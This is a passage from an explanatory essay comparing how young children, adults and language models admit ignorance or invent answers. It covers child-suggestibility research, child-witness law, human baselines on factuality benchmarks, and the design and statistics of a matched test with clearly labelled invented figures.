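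The percentages are shares of trials, with two trials of each type per child. The last column rules out that the children just liked saying "no". In an earlier version with 66 children, the partner asked, "Can you tell me which animal it is?" When they couldn't tell, three-year-olds showed uncertainty in 84% of trials and five-year-olds in 89%. But Meyer and colleagues counted any sign of uncertainty, including saying "Lion?" with a rising voice or trying to peek through the clear window.

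So many three-year-olds can say that they don't know which of three toys is in a box. It is less clear why these children did so much better than those in the 2012 and 2016 studies. Meyer and colleagues favor the explanation that people first learn to talk about their own uncertainty to cooperate with others, so children do it best with a partner who needs the information. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows of the table, which differ only in who asked. The gap of 18 percentage points fits this explanation but wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.11).

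The setting can't explain everything, because the three-year-olds did better than those in the earlier studies even when the adult who had hidden the toy asked the question. Meyer and colleagues suggest that the box made the difference between seeing and not seeing unusually obvious. The warm-up may also have helped, because it taught the children that it was fine to say they didn't know. A clear instruction of this kind helped Waterman and Blades's six-year-olds.

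Knowing or not knowing affected the five-year-olds' answers less than the three-year-olds'. This is also puzzling, because an ability that grows with age should have made the older children better. Perhaps five-year-olds are keener to help a partner who asks, although that would fit poorly with the theory that a partner makes children more candid.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to randomly assign children to a partner or an examiner, with or without the warm-up, and with the new box or a plain one. They would also need larger groups than the 32 and 33 children Meyer and colleagues had. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 63% and 45% requires about 60 to 120 children per group, depending on how similar each child's two answers are. If children with a plain box and no warm-up overclaimed to both the partner and the examiner, the partner would not be the explanation.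 If they overclaimed only to the examiner, the standard task would have been underestimating three-year-olds.

### Signs of doubt before words

Both sides of this dispute accept that children respond to uncertainty well before they can reliably report it. In a 2016 experiment by Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider, 20-month-olds asked for help when they were unsure where a toy was, though they were too young to explain what they didn't know.

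Pictures can help slightly older children show that they are unsure. Lyons and Ghetti (2011) and others showed preschoolers blurry images and asked what was in them. The children then showed how confident they were by pointing to a picture of a person who looked sure, neutral or unsure. After some training with the pictures, children aged three to five pointed more towards the unsure person when they had got the answer wrong. Meyer and colleagues, who describe this work, note that it had found the ability in three-year-olds only after training or other preparation. A blurry image may also make the test easier, since the child can see why she is unsure. Meyer and colleagues' own results hint at this, as three-year-olds admitted ignorance in 81% of trials at the blurred window and 63% at the opaque side, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

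Young children can behave as if they are uncertain even when they say that they know. The three- and four-year-olds tested by Kim, Paulus and their colleagues were less willing to tell another person what was in the box when they had only partial knowledge, and they made more gestures of uncertainty. But when the experimenter asked whether they knew, they claimed that they did. *When children can explain why they believe a claim* (Hermansen, Mathisen and Ronfard, 2024) describes a similar result from Lapidow and colleagues. Four- and five-year-olds reported about the same confidence that a shape was present whether it was visible, half hidden or completely hidden. But when they could choose a window to explore, they most often chose the one with the completely hidden shape.

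Children's reports of uncertainty become more accurate between the ages of three and seven. Until then, a written transcript may make a child look more confident than she seemed in person, because it omits the shrug or long look at a parent that would warn most adults not to rely on her answer. The critic who predicted that a toddler might stare blankly may have been thinking partly of such cues.

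### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a question can help show whether a language model was guessing, but a child remembers the first time and may wonder why the adult is asking again.

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2020), in *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions*, argue that changing the answer can be a sensible response. They looked at recorded conversations between mothers and children aged two to six, and found 84 answers that they could check and to which the mother had responded in some way. The mother repeated her question, or otherwise prompted the child to try again, after 8% of the correct answers and 35% of the wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives what a child should conclude from this:

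odds that the answer is wrong = odds beforehand × *P*(asked again | wrong) / *P*(asked again | right)

The fraction is 0.35/0.08, or about 4.4, though this is very rough because the figures come from just 12 repeated questions. If a child has guessed between two cups, the odds that she is wrong start at 1 to 1, so being asked again should raise her estimate that she is wrong from 50% to about 81%, and she should switch. If she was 95% sure of her answer, the same question raises the chance of a mistake from 5% to only about 19%, and she should keep it. None of this applies when the adult doesn't know the answer either, because then the two probabilities in the fraction are equal.

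Bonawitz and colleagues tested that prediction on 224 children, mostly aged four and five. In most of the experiments, the child guessed which of two cups had a sticker inside. The experimenter, who had either looked in the cups or said that she hadn't, then asked, "Is that your final guess?" and which cup the child thought held the sticker. When the experimenter knew the answer, 62 of 112 children (55%) switched cups, compared with 31 of 112 (28%) when she didn't.

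Three of the four experiments began with practice rounds, in which the children got used to being asked twice. Without practice, the rates fell to 39% and 14%, perhaps because some children thought the experimenter hadn't heard them. The experimenter's knowledge still had an effect, which is good evidence that the children were drawing a conclusion about her. If they had just forgotten their first guess, it wouldn't have mattered whether she had looked. The older half of the children also switched somewhat more often than the younger half when the experimenter knew the answer, which we wouldn't expect if poor memory were the cause.

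These children were guessing, so the figures don't show how often a child would abandon something she knows. Bonawitz and colleagues cite studies of children's memories of events in which children do seem to do this. Krahenbuhl, Blades and Eiser (2009) found that children as young as four changed more than a quarter of their answers when an interviewer repeated the questions, and became less accurate. Howie and colleagues (2004) found that four-year-olds changed fewer answers when the interviewer explained why the question was being repeated. Giving that explanation would be an easy precaution in any test that repeats questions.

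Repeated questions could also have inflated the results of the experiment with the three-sided box. A child who said "Lion" and then heard "Do you know this?" might have said "no" only because the second question suggested a mistake. Meyer and colleagues found that about 90% of the three-year-olds' admissions to the partner came in reply to the first question, compared with about 70% of their admissions to the adult who had hidden the toy. Counting only first replies to that adult would lower the 45% in the table to roughly 32%, close to the 30% found in 2016. On this rough calculation, the follow-up question may explain much of the unexpected improvement without a partner, and the evidence that a partner helps looks a little stronger than in the published comparison.

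### What to expect at each age

The table shows how often people admitted they didn't know. For ages two to five, the yes/no column gives the number of children who did so at least once when asked Fritzley and colleagues' 18 questions. The other figures are shares of participants or trials, so the columns can't be compared directly.

| Age | Yes/no question with no answer | Open question with no answer | "Do you know which toy it is?" |
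|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 30 children | no figure | no figure |
| 3 | 1 of 30 children | no figure | 22% to 81% of trials, depending on the set-up |
| 4 | 4 of 30 children | no figure | about 30% of trials (ages 3 and 4 together) |
| 5 | 10 of 30 children | most children (ages 5 to 9) | 61% of trials with a partner |
| 6 to 9 | about 24% of children (ages 5 to 9) | most children (ages 5 to 9) | better from about age 6, no figure |
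| Adults | nearly four-fifths (stories), 43% of questions (made-up verbs) | most adults | no figure |

The 24% is the remainder from IVN's second-hand figure and deserves less trust than the rest.

The most important gap is in the middle column. None of these experiments counted how often children under five say "I don't know" to an open question they can't answer. The closest is the version where the partner asked three-year-olds to name the animal, but its 84% includes guesses such as "Lion?" and attempts to peek. The question about *Doctor Fry* was open, so the critic's remark about toddlers depends on figures missing from that column.

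## How accurate young children are about what they have seen

Children often answer questions even when they have no way of knowing the answer, especially yes-or-no questions. Courts have long had to decide how far to trust children's answers about things they have seen. Judges in the United States and England used to decide first whether a child was fit to testify. They now let almost any child testify and let the jury decide whether the child is right.

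### What courts require of a child witness

In *Wheeler v. United States* (1895), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a murdered man's young son could testify at the murder trial. The boy was four when his father died and almost five and a half at the trial. Before testifying, he told the court that he knew the difference between the truth and a lie, and that if he lied, "the bad man would get him" and the court would put him in jail. The trial judge accepted him as a witness, and the Supreme Court agreed. It held that a child's competence depended on his intelligence and whether he understood the difference between truth and falsehood and his duty to tell the truth, rather than on a precise age. The Court added that nobody would think of calling a child of two or three as a witness.

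Federal law now starts from the opposite assumption. The U.S. Code's *Child victims' and child witnesses' rights*, which dates from 1990, tells courts to presume that a child is competent. A judge may examine a child's competence only if one side offers proof that she is incompetent and there are compelling reasons to look into it, and her age alone isn't one. The examination then focuses on whether she can understand and answer simple questions. (Some American jurisdictions still require an inquiry for children under ten, according to *Child Competency and Testimony*.)

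A witness can be competent to testify and still get things wrong. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Allen J* (1997), a 13-year-old with learning difficulties said she was eleven and answered "true" when asked whether it was good or bad to tell a lie. The appeal court held that such answers bear on a witness's credibility, not her competence.

English judges took longer to accept young children's evidence. In 1958 Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, thought it "ridiculous" to suppose that a jury would attach any value to a five-year-old's evidence. Under the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, people of any age can give evidence unless they can't understand the questions or can't give answers that others can understand.

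The Court of Appeal applied this rule in R v Barker (2010) to a girl who testified at four and a half about a sexual assault that took place before she was three. Cooper and Wurtzel write in *through the eyes of child* that the defence wanted the judge to apply further tests of competence, but the court refused to add to the statute. The defence also complained that one of the girl's answers didn't follow from the question. The court pointed out that the lawyer had asked two questions at once and the girl had answered the second. Age is still relevant, as Solicitors Journal's *A matter of time* explains, but it doesn't determine whether a particular child can testify.

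Neither country requires a child to be free from error. She has to understand the questions and give intelligible answers, which is a low standard. The law then relies on adults to work out which answers are true.

### Free accounts and direct questions

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what happened, so they often stage an event and question children about it later. For *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports* (1995), Leichtman and Ceci had a man named Sam Stone visit children aged three to six at their day-care centres. During the visit, which took about two minutes, he said hello, remarked that the story the teacher was reading was one of his favourites, walked round the room and waved goodbye.

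The control group of 47 children had a neutral interview once a week for the next four weeks. Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked each child to describe everything that had happened. None accused Sam Stone of anything he hadn't done, and many correctly recalled that he had walked around, greeted them or waved. The interviewer then mentioned hearing something about a book and a teddy bear, and asked what the child knew. Sam Stone hadn't damaged either, but 4 of 40 answers from the three- and four-year-olds (10%) and 2 of 54 from the five- and six-year-olds (4%) indicated that he had done something to the book or the bear.

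In a free account, a child can leave out whatever she can't remember without having to say "I don't know". A direct question removes that option, but this does little harm when she knows the answer, as with the questions that could be answered from Waterman and colleagues' stories.

*Children's Elaboration of Forensically Relevant Information in Response to Invitations* describes preschoolers' replies to open prompts as often brief and incomplete, though frequently about as accurate as older children's. Saywitz, Lyon and Goodman (2017) similarly conclude in *When Interviewing Children* that children's statements are quite accurate but that omissions are common. Counting only false statements would therefore overstate the reliability of a child who said very little.

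As children forget, their free accounts seem to lose detail more than accuracy. In an experiment reported in *Inconsistent findings for the eyes closed effect in children*, children interviewed immediately gave an average of 7.9 correct details and 1.4 incorrect ones. Those interviewed a week later gave 5.9 correct details and 1.3 incorrect ones, so the correct share fell only from about 85% to 82%. They also answered fewer specific questions correctly, 9.4 compared with 11.7.

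Even older children make many mistakes when answering specific questions. In *Eye-closure increases children's memory accuracy for visual material*, Mastroberardino and Vredeveldt (2014) showed 120 children aged eight to eleven a five-minute film of a theft. They then asked the children 18 open-ended questions about details and told them to say "don't know" instead of guessing. On average, the children answered about 73% of the questions correctly and 17% wrongly, and said "don't know" to 9%. About half of them had to look at or listen to Hebrew words during the questioning, which lowered their scores on visual details. But children who faced a blank screen still got about 15% wrong.

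The overall figures give a hallucination rate of about 65% by the AA-Omniscience formula, even though the children got nearly three-quarters of the questions right. The rate is probably so high because many of the wrong answers were honest errors of memory, and a child who misremembers something has no reason to say "don't know".

### The Sam Stone experiment

Leichtman and Ceci divided the 129 children outside the control group into three groups to test how adults could influence a child's report.

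In the stereotype group, research assistants visited the children once a week for the month before Sam Stone came. They told the children twelve stories about him, in which he was always kind and clumsy. In one story, he borrowed a Barbie, tripped on the stairs and broke the doll's arm. These children then had the same neutral interviews as the control group.

The suggestion group heard no stories, but in all four weekly interviews the interviewer implied that Sam Stone had ripped a book and dirtied a teddy bear. At the first interview, the interviewer showed each child a torn book and a stained bear and asked who had done it. If a child said "I don't know", the interviewer asked who might have done it. By the second interview, the interviewer spoke as if Sam Stone were guilty and asked whether he had used scissors or his hands. The fourth group got both the stories and the suggestive interviews.

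All the children had the same final interview at ten weeks. After the open request and the questions about the book and the bear, the interviewer asked any child who had claimed something false whether she had seen it with her own eyes. If she said yes, the interviewer gently challenged her ("You didn't really see him do this, did you?").

| Group and age | Children | Volunteered a false claim | False claim after direct questions | Claimed to have seen it | Kept to it when challenged |
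|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, 3–4 | 20 | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Control, 5–6 | 27 | 0% | 4% | 0% | no one to challenge |
| Stereotype, 3–4 | 19 | 0% | 37% | 18% | 10% |
| Stereotype, 5–6 | 20 | 0% | roughly half the rate at 3–4 | roughly half the rate at 3–4 | 2.5% |
| Suggestion, 3–4 | 29 | 21% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Suggestion, 5–6 | 22 | 14% | 38% | no figure | 9% |
| Both, 3–4 | 22 | 46% | 72% | 44% | 21% |
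| Both, 5–6 | 17 | 30% | lower than at 3–4 | lower than at 3–4 | lower than at 3–4 |

The percentages for volunteered claims are shares of children, while most of the others are shares of answers, and each child could make two false claims.

Children who heard stories about a clumsy man said nothing false in their free accounts as a result, but the stories more than tripled the younger children's false claims in response to direct questions. Suggestive interviews had a greater effect because they also changed what children volunteered. Free recall is normally the most reliable part of an interview, and Leichtman and Ceci note that errors in it are rare in other studies of suggestion. Yet nearly half of the three- and four-year-olds who had both the stories and the suggestive interviews brought up a torn book or a dirty bear without prompting.

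The challenge reduced false claims of having seen something from 44% to 21% among the younger children in that group. But the interviewer challenged only false claims, so the experiment can't show how many children would have withdrawn true ones. "You didn't really see him do this, did you?" is also a leading question, and a child who had accepted an adult's earlier suggestion may simply have accepted this one too.

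Children who had already made more inaccurate reports were also more likely to make another. Among younger children, the chance was 36% after one inaccurate report and 49% after two. Among older children, it was 23% and 36%. Earlier errors may lead to later ones, but the same pattern would appear if some children were more suggestible than others.

Leichtman and Ceci assigned whole classrooms to the groups so that children wouldn't hear about different interviews from their classmates. The four groups shared only eight classrooms, and children in the same class talk to each other, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would usually be with 176 children. No children in the control group gave false accounts, while almost half in the combined group did, and that gap is probably too large to be explained by differences between classrooms.

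The Sam Stone experiment wasn't designed to separate false memories from deference to adults, so it is harder to tell what the children believed. Questions about how Sam Stone tore the book may have led them to picture him doing it and later mistake the picture for a memory. Or they may have remembered the visit correctly but trusted the adults more than themselves.

A real case shows how deference to adults can produce false confidence. In Texas v. Macias, a death-row case described by Leichtman and Ceci, a child testified that she had seen the defendant with blood on his shirt and a weapon in his hand. Her mother had often told her that he was a bad man, and adults had questioned her repeatedly. Years later, she said she hadn't known at first whether the red on his shirt was blood or chilli, as he worked in a salsa factory. She said of the people questioning her, "I thought they wanted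 me to be certain, so I said I was certain". She made this new statement twelve days before his scheduled execution. It led to a stay, and he eventually went free.

### Whether adults can spot a false account

The critic who wrote about *Doctor Fry* thought a toddler who made something up would fool nobody. Leichtman and Ceci tested something close to this by showing videotapes of three children from the combined group to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. The audience knew that all three children had seen the same visit, but not what had happened during it.

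A three-year-old girl claimed that Sam Stone had thrown things in the air, ripped a book and dirtied a bear, and that a second Sam Stone had come with him. A four-year-old girl said only that he had come in, said hello and walked around, which was accurate. A five-year-old boy began accurately, but when prompted he described Sam Stone ripping a page and painting ice cream onto the bear with a brush.

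The professionals rated the three-year-old most credible and the accurate four-year-old least credible. They correctly doubted that there was a second Sam Stone and were undecided about the dirty bear, but they were fairly sure that Sam Stone had thrown something and torn the book. Overall, they scored 0.52 at telling true events from false ones, where guessing would score 0.5. The inaccurate girl spoke for three and a half minutes and gave the most detail, and that detail may have made her account persuasive. The accurate one had little to report and finished in just over a minute.

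Leichtman and Ceci later showed the same tapes to more than 1,500 mental health professionals and got the same result, so the first audience is very unlikely to have been unusual. But the tapes showed only three children, all coherent and confident speakers, and the result might not hold for others. Better evidence comes from a separate set of tapes of ten children, on which professionals again did no better than chance.

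All of these children had been interviewed repeatedly for weeks about things that never happened. A child who blurts out "lion" when asked what is in a box has had no such rehearsal, and adults might well notice that her answer is false. The experiment therefore shows that a young child can mislead experts, but not that she usually would. Its results also cannot be compared directly with those of Zhou and colleagues, whose volunteers judged models' answers, because Leichtman and Ceci report average ratings instead of the share of false statements that people believed.

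### What a structured interview changes

If adults can't reliably identify false accounts afterwards, it makes sense to prevent them. Researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development (NICHD) developed an interview script for this purpose, the NICHD protocol. The interviewer first tells the child that she may say "I don't know" and has her practise by describing an ordinary recent event. The interviewer then asks her to tell everything that happened, and follows up with open prompts that use her own words, such as "You said he had a bag. Tell me about the bag." The interviewer asks yes/no questions last, and only if something important is still missing.

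Much of the benefit comes from getting more of the details through free recall instead of direct questions. Suppose that 95% of the details a child gives in free recall are right, but only 75% of those she gives in reply to direct questions. An interview that yields 10 details from free recall and 30 from direct questions will be 80% accurate. If 30 come from free recall and 10 from direct questions, accuracy rises to 90%, although the child's memory is no better.

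*Young Children* describes two studies of real investigations. Interviewers who used the protocol followed recommended practice more closely, and children gave them more details from free recall. With the protocol, children aged four to six gave about as many details per open prompt as those aged seven and eight. Most real investigations have no recording of the events, so these studies can't show directly that the extra details were true.

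Brown, Lamb and colleagues (2013), in *The NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, interviewed 128 children aged five to seven about a staged event four to six weeks after it happened. Open prompts produced more detailed answers than narrower ones, and the answers were no less accurate. Children responded best if they had practised with open prompts beforehand.

However, a good interview can't undo the effects of an earlier bad one. The final Sam Stone interview followed much of the same advice, with a new interviewer who began by asking for everything the child remembered. Nearly half of the youngest children who had heard both the stories and the suggestions still gave false accounts.

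### Suggestions that children resist

Brown and colleagues also asked children about a visit to a fire station that had never taken place, and 14 of 128 (10.9%) gave a false report. Magnusson (2020) cites this result as a warning that errors occur even under a good protocol, but it also means that nearly nine in ten children didn't invent a visit when an adult brought one up.

Sam Stone's visit was brief and dull, and the suggestions concerned minor damage that a child could easily have missed, such as a torn book, which is much less memorable than a fire station. Leichtman and Ceci acknowledge that events in criminal cases are often more striking, which should make children harder to mislead about them. But they also cite an estimate that children in court cases have already had 4 to 11 forensic interviews on average. That estimate doesn't show how many of the interviews are as suggestive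 as those in the experiment.

Young children make fewer false reports than adults on one memory test. An experimenter reads out a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream, pillow" and later asks which words were on it. Many adults confidently remember "sleep", which wasn't there. Young children make this mistake less often, probably because they are slower to connect the words by meaning, so "sleep" comes to mind less readily.

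A three-year-old may be easy to persuade that Sam Stone tore a book, but she is less likely than her parents to supply a missing word because it fits. This error depends on what a person knows, so it reverses the usual effect of age.

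## Building a fair comparison between children, adults and models

A human baseline is the score of a described group of people on the same questions as the model, under stated conditions. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a model's error rate is high or low by human standards. Published baselines vary widely, and a figure that seems to represent people in general may come from one person with a search engine.

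### Two scores of 94%

Two well-known benchmarks have human scores of about 94%, and neither shows what an ordinary adult knows.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. One outside researcher answered 250 of them, with internet access and a suggested two minutes per question, and 94% of the answers were true. The best model was a version of GPT-3 that is now long out of date, and 58% of its answers were true.

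"I have no comment" counts as true on this test, so giving that answer to every question would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted the answers that were both true and informative. The person tested scored 87% on this measure and GPT-3 scored 21%. UnifiedQA, a tiny model with 60 million parameters, matched GPT-3's 58% for truth, but only 8% of its answers were both true and informative.

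The way the questions were chosen also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage to the person. For just over half of them, Lin and colleagues first tried candidate questions on GPT-3 and dropped any that it consistently got right, but they didn't drop the ones that people found easy.

The other score comes from SimpleQA. To check its answer key, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had an AI trainer (a person who writes and checks material for models) answer 1,000 of the questions. An automatic grader marked 94.4% of them correct. Of the 56 answers marked wrong, 15 were actually right, 13 were incomplete or contradicted the trainer's own source, and 28 revealed faults in the questions or the key.

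The trainer could consult sources, so the 94.4% score measures how often a careful search leads to the expected answer. Few people could recall the day Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold, which is one of the questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best of the models tested at the time, got 42.7% without search, so its score is not directly comparable with the trainer's.

### Adults and models on the same questions

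Some trivia tournaments are a natural test of abstention. A moderator reads out clues that get steadily easier, and a team can interrupt with an answer at any point. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong interruption can lose the team 5, so a team that isn't sure does better to keep quiet.

In *GRACE*, Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) held matches between 17 teams of experienced players and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral 7B. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers substantially more often than the human teams. On a question about Van Gogh's self-portraits, GPT-4o interrupted early to answer "Rodin statues", while the human team waited and answered correctly. At most points in a typical question, the better models guessed more accurately than all but the top quarter of players, but the players were better at choosing when to answer.

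That result is limited evidence against Amodei's suspicion that models hallucinate less than humans, because the models didn't choose when to interrupt. Sung and colleagues set the confidence threshold at which each model interrupted, using records of people playing on existing questions that weren't written to fool models. The new questions were much harder because the writers had revised them until they misled GPT-3.5. A threshold that works on easy questions may be too low for hard ones, which would produce early wrong answers. In every subject, GPT-4o also had a slightly better ratio of correct to incorrect interruptions than the humans, so the evidence against it is weaker than against GPT-4.

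In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary adults instead of quiz players. They asked 110 Americans and four chatbots 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as whether its women's basketball team had a higher average grade than the men's team. The data weren't public, so everyone had to make an educated guess. Each question had two options, so random guessing would get 15 right on average. Each respondent then estimated how many of their answers were correct. Each chatbot took the test 100 times.

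| | Correct, out of 30 | Own estimate | Average distance between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 15.5 | 16.7 | 4.3 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.9 | 6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 3.6 |

As a group, the adults overestimated their scores by little more than one question, while ChatGPT overestimated by nearly seven. But the group figure is small because some adults guessed far too high and others far too low, so their errors largely cancelled out. Individual adults were off by 4.3 questions on average. By that measure, Claude Sonnet was clearly more accurate than the adults. Gemini and Haiku were slightly more accurate too, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

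The results also depended on the questions. On 22 trivia questions in an earlier experiment by Cash and colleagues, the adults got 11.5 right and estimated 9.7, whereas Gemini got 9.8 right and estimated 16.5. Both experiments required an answer to every question, so the results concern confidence and not abstention.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, lists what to state about a human baseline: the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. These four baselines have little in common on these points.

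| Baseline | People | Search | Declining to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | one outside researcher | allowed | counted as true |
| Wei and colleagues | an AI trainer | allowed | nobody did |
| Sung and colleagues | 17 teams of experienced quiz players | none, in a live quiz | possible, by not interrupting |
| Cash and colleagues | 110 adults recruited online | useless, as the data weren't public | not possible |

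None of these studies settles whether Amodei was right, and the models they tested date from early 2025 or before. To test his claim, researchers would need to ask ordinary adults and current models closed-book questions and let both decline to answer.

### Tests that children and models have both taken

Most published comparisons with children are about reasoning. Van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and 73 children aged seven to ten on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. In one of the tests, Sally puts a ball in a box and leaves, and Anne moves it to a basket. The child or model has to say where Sally will look for the ball, and why.

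Most of the models did worse than the children overall, while GPT-4 did much better. But it fell well below the children on newly written stories about what one character thinks another believes. A matched test needs new material because the original stories are probably in the training text, so a model can do well on them without being able to handle new ones.

The study doesn't show how often anyone invented an answer. An explanation earned up to two points, but a child who made up a wrong one would have got zero, the same as a child who left the box empty.

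The children averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the Sally story, although children from about the age of four can usually say where Sally will look. Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the low score partly to the extra demand for an explanation and partly to the format, since the children had to read the story on a screen and type their answers. Five-year-olds would do even worse with a keyboard, so a test that includes them has to be spoken.

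Other researchers have compared children with models on different tasks. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) covers cognitive tasks for vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. KiVA (2025), by Eunice Yiu, Alison Gopnik and others, consists of visual analogies. *Comparing machines and children*, a 2023 study cited in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026), used experiments from developmental psychology to assess Google's LaMDA model. Scores on these tasks can test the critic's remark about toddlers only if the researchers count wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance.

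### How to build a matched test

A fair test needs material that is equally new to the child and the model. Trivia is unsuitable because the model has absorbed much more of it than the child has. A short picture story works better because the researcher controls what each respondent has been told.

Suppose a researcher reads five-year-olds a story about Nell, who takes a red kite to the beach with her father on a day when the sun shines all day long. They eat cheese sandwiches for lunch. Then her father shows her a toy lion, a toy bear and a toy sheep, and hides one in a box while she isn't looking. The model gets the same words and pictures.

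A fair comparison requires checking what each respondent knows. A child who can't name colours will fail the question about the kite for a reason that has nothing to do with honesty, and so will a model that misreads the picture. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) describes a set of 2,337 answerable questions. The researchers assumed the models knew the answers because Wikipedia contained them. It is safer to ask both respondents, before the story, to name the colours and animals in other pictures. If either fails, the researcher should drop the related question for both, so that they still face the same test.

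**A fair comparison should use four sets of questions.** Someone who knows only the story can't answer the questions in the last three sets in the table, but these sets cause different problems. Young children find it especially hard to admit ignorance when they know the possible answers. Some models that rarely invent missing figures still readily accept a false assumption.

| Set | Example | A good reply |
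|---|---|---|
| Known | "What did Nell have for lunch?" | "Cheese sandwiches" |
| Partly known | "Which animal is in the box?" | "I don't know" |
| Never shown | "What did Nell have for breakfast?" | "I don't know" |
| False premise | "What did Nell do when it rained?" | "It didn't rain" |

The questions about lunch and breakfast are deliberately alike. If unanswerable questions sounded odd, a respondent could learn to decline odd-sounding questions without checking the story. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* describes a similar precaution. Its 1,032 unanswerable questions came from websites such as Quora, and three analysts had to agree that each had no answer. The researchers then picked the answerable questions closest to them in meaning.

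The known questions also help identify respondents who decline to answer everything. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on things that don't exist and found that models that often abstained on these also tended to abstain more on real things.

The child and the model should get exactly the same wording and the same permission to abstain, because wording alone can double the hallucination rate. In *PhantomBench*, the models hallucinated on 33.4% of questions about what a non-existent thing meant, but on only 16.2% of questions about whether it existed.

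The children and the model should also get the same permission to say "I don't know" and the same practice question. The interviewer should be someone who hasn't seen the story and says so, because children are more willing to admit ignorance to such a person. The model's prompt should include the same statement. To find out how much the permission matters, the researcher can leave it out for a second group of children and a second set of conversations with the model.

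Researchers can ask the model each question ten times, each time in a new conversation. Repeating a question can change a child's answer, so it is better to ask her a new question of the same kind, such as one about a second box or another missing meal, and see whether she admits ignorance again.

**Children, adults and models should all be scored by the same rules.** Two people should grade typed transcripts without being told who gave which answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer may be missing from the list of accepted ones, so exact matching is too strict. If the list contains only "sheep", for example, exact matching would wrongly count a child's "baa-lamb" as a hallucination.

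Hedged guesses should be scored by the same rule for children, adults and models. SimpleQA's grader marks a wrong name as wrong even if the model adds that it isn't sure, but AA-Omniscience's grader can treat a similar reply as an abstention. Using different rules for different groups could therefore make their scores differ even if they answered the same way. Silence and empty replies should also have a separate category, because neither is an admission of ignorance.

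This test is about unsupported claims, so it should count a lucky guess as a hallucination, whether a child or a model makes it. If a child says "the lion" with no way of knowing what is in the box, her answer is unsupported even if the box does contain the lion.

### An invented result for 40 children and one model

In an example with made-up figures, 40 five-year-olds take the test, each with a different version of the story and 20 questions. The model gets the same stories and questions, so the children and the model each give 800 answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, no child hedges or stays silent, and neither does the model. The model answers each question only once, and replies such as "It didn't rain" count as abstentions.

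| Invented results | Children: correct / false or unsupported / abstained | Model: correct / false or unsupported / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Known (400 questions) | 340 / 28 / 32 | 392 / 6 / 2 |
| Partly known (160) | 0 / 76 / 84 | 0 / 24 / 136 |
| Never shown (120) | 0 / 30 / 90 | 0 / 60 / 60 |
| False premise (120) | 0 / 26 / 94 | 0 / 94 / 26 |
| **All (800)** | **340 / 160 / 300** | **392 / 184 / 224** |

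The AA-Omniscience formulas then give these scores. The last row deducts three points for each false answer instead of one.

| Score | Children | Model | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of all questions | 42.5% | 49.0% | model |
| Hallucination rate, out of questions not answered correctly | 34.8% | 45.1% | children |
| Index (penalty 1) | 22.5 | 26.0 | model |
| Score with penalty 3 | −17.5 | −20.0 | children |

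(Nobody could have an accuracy above 50%, because half of the questions have no supported answer.)

The model gives 52 more correct answers than the children and 24 more false ones. If a correct answer earns one point, the model scores higher as long as the penalty for a false answer is below 52/24, or about 2.2 points. Someone who wants help with a quiz might accept the extra false answers, but a court would not.

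The mix of questions matters as much as the formula. Without the false-premise questions, the children's hallucination rate would be 134/340, or 39%, and the model's would be 90/288, or 31%, so the model would have the lower rate instead. A researcher could therefore select questions that favor either group. Publishing the results for each set of questions separately, as in the first table, makes such selection much harder to hide.

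### The margin of error

The gap of 10.3 percentage points between the two hallucination rates looks solid because it is based on 868 answers, 460 from the children and 408 from the model. If all the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error for the gap would be about 6.5 points.

They aren't independent, because a child who bluffs about the box will probably bluff about breakfast too. Twenty answers from one child therefore give less information than one answer from each of 20 children. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by

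√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of answers per child and *ρ* is the correlation between two answers from the same child. The children's 460 answers come to 11.5 per child. If *ρ* is 0.2, the correction is √3.1, or about 1.8, which raises the standard error from 2.2 points to 3.9. With the same correlation between the model's answers to one story, its standard error rises from 2.5 points to about 4.1.

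The margin of error for the gap is then about 11 points, so the result is compatible with no difference. A study would need nearly 100 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. This calculation is approximate, partly because some children contribute more answers to the rate than others. A more accurate method is to resample whole children many times, each with the model's answers to the same story, and measure how much the gap varies.

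Running the model more often would help only a little, because it would make the model's own rate more precise but add nothing about the children. Also, 100 runs of one model are not equivalent to 100 people, since they show how steady that model is, not how models in general behave. When Cash and colleagues asked for estimates out of 30, the adults' estimates had a standard deviation of 4.3, while each chatbot's had a standard deviation between 1.1 and 1.4.

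The margin of error also reflects only which children and stories were chosen. If the 40 stories all use the same three false premises, one badly worded question could account for much of the model's poor result on that set. The researcher should vary the questions as well as the names and colours.

### Whether adults would believe the answers

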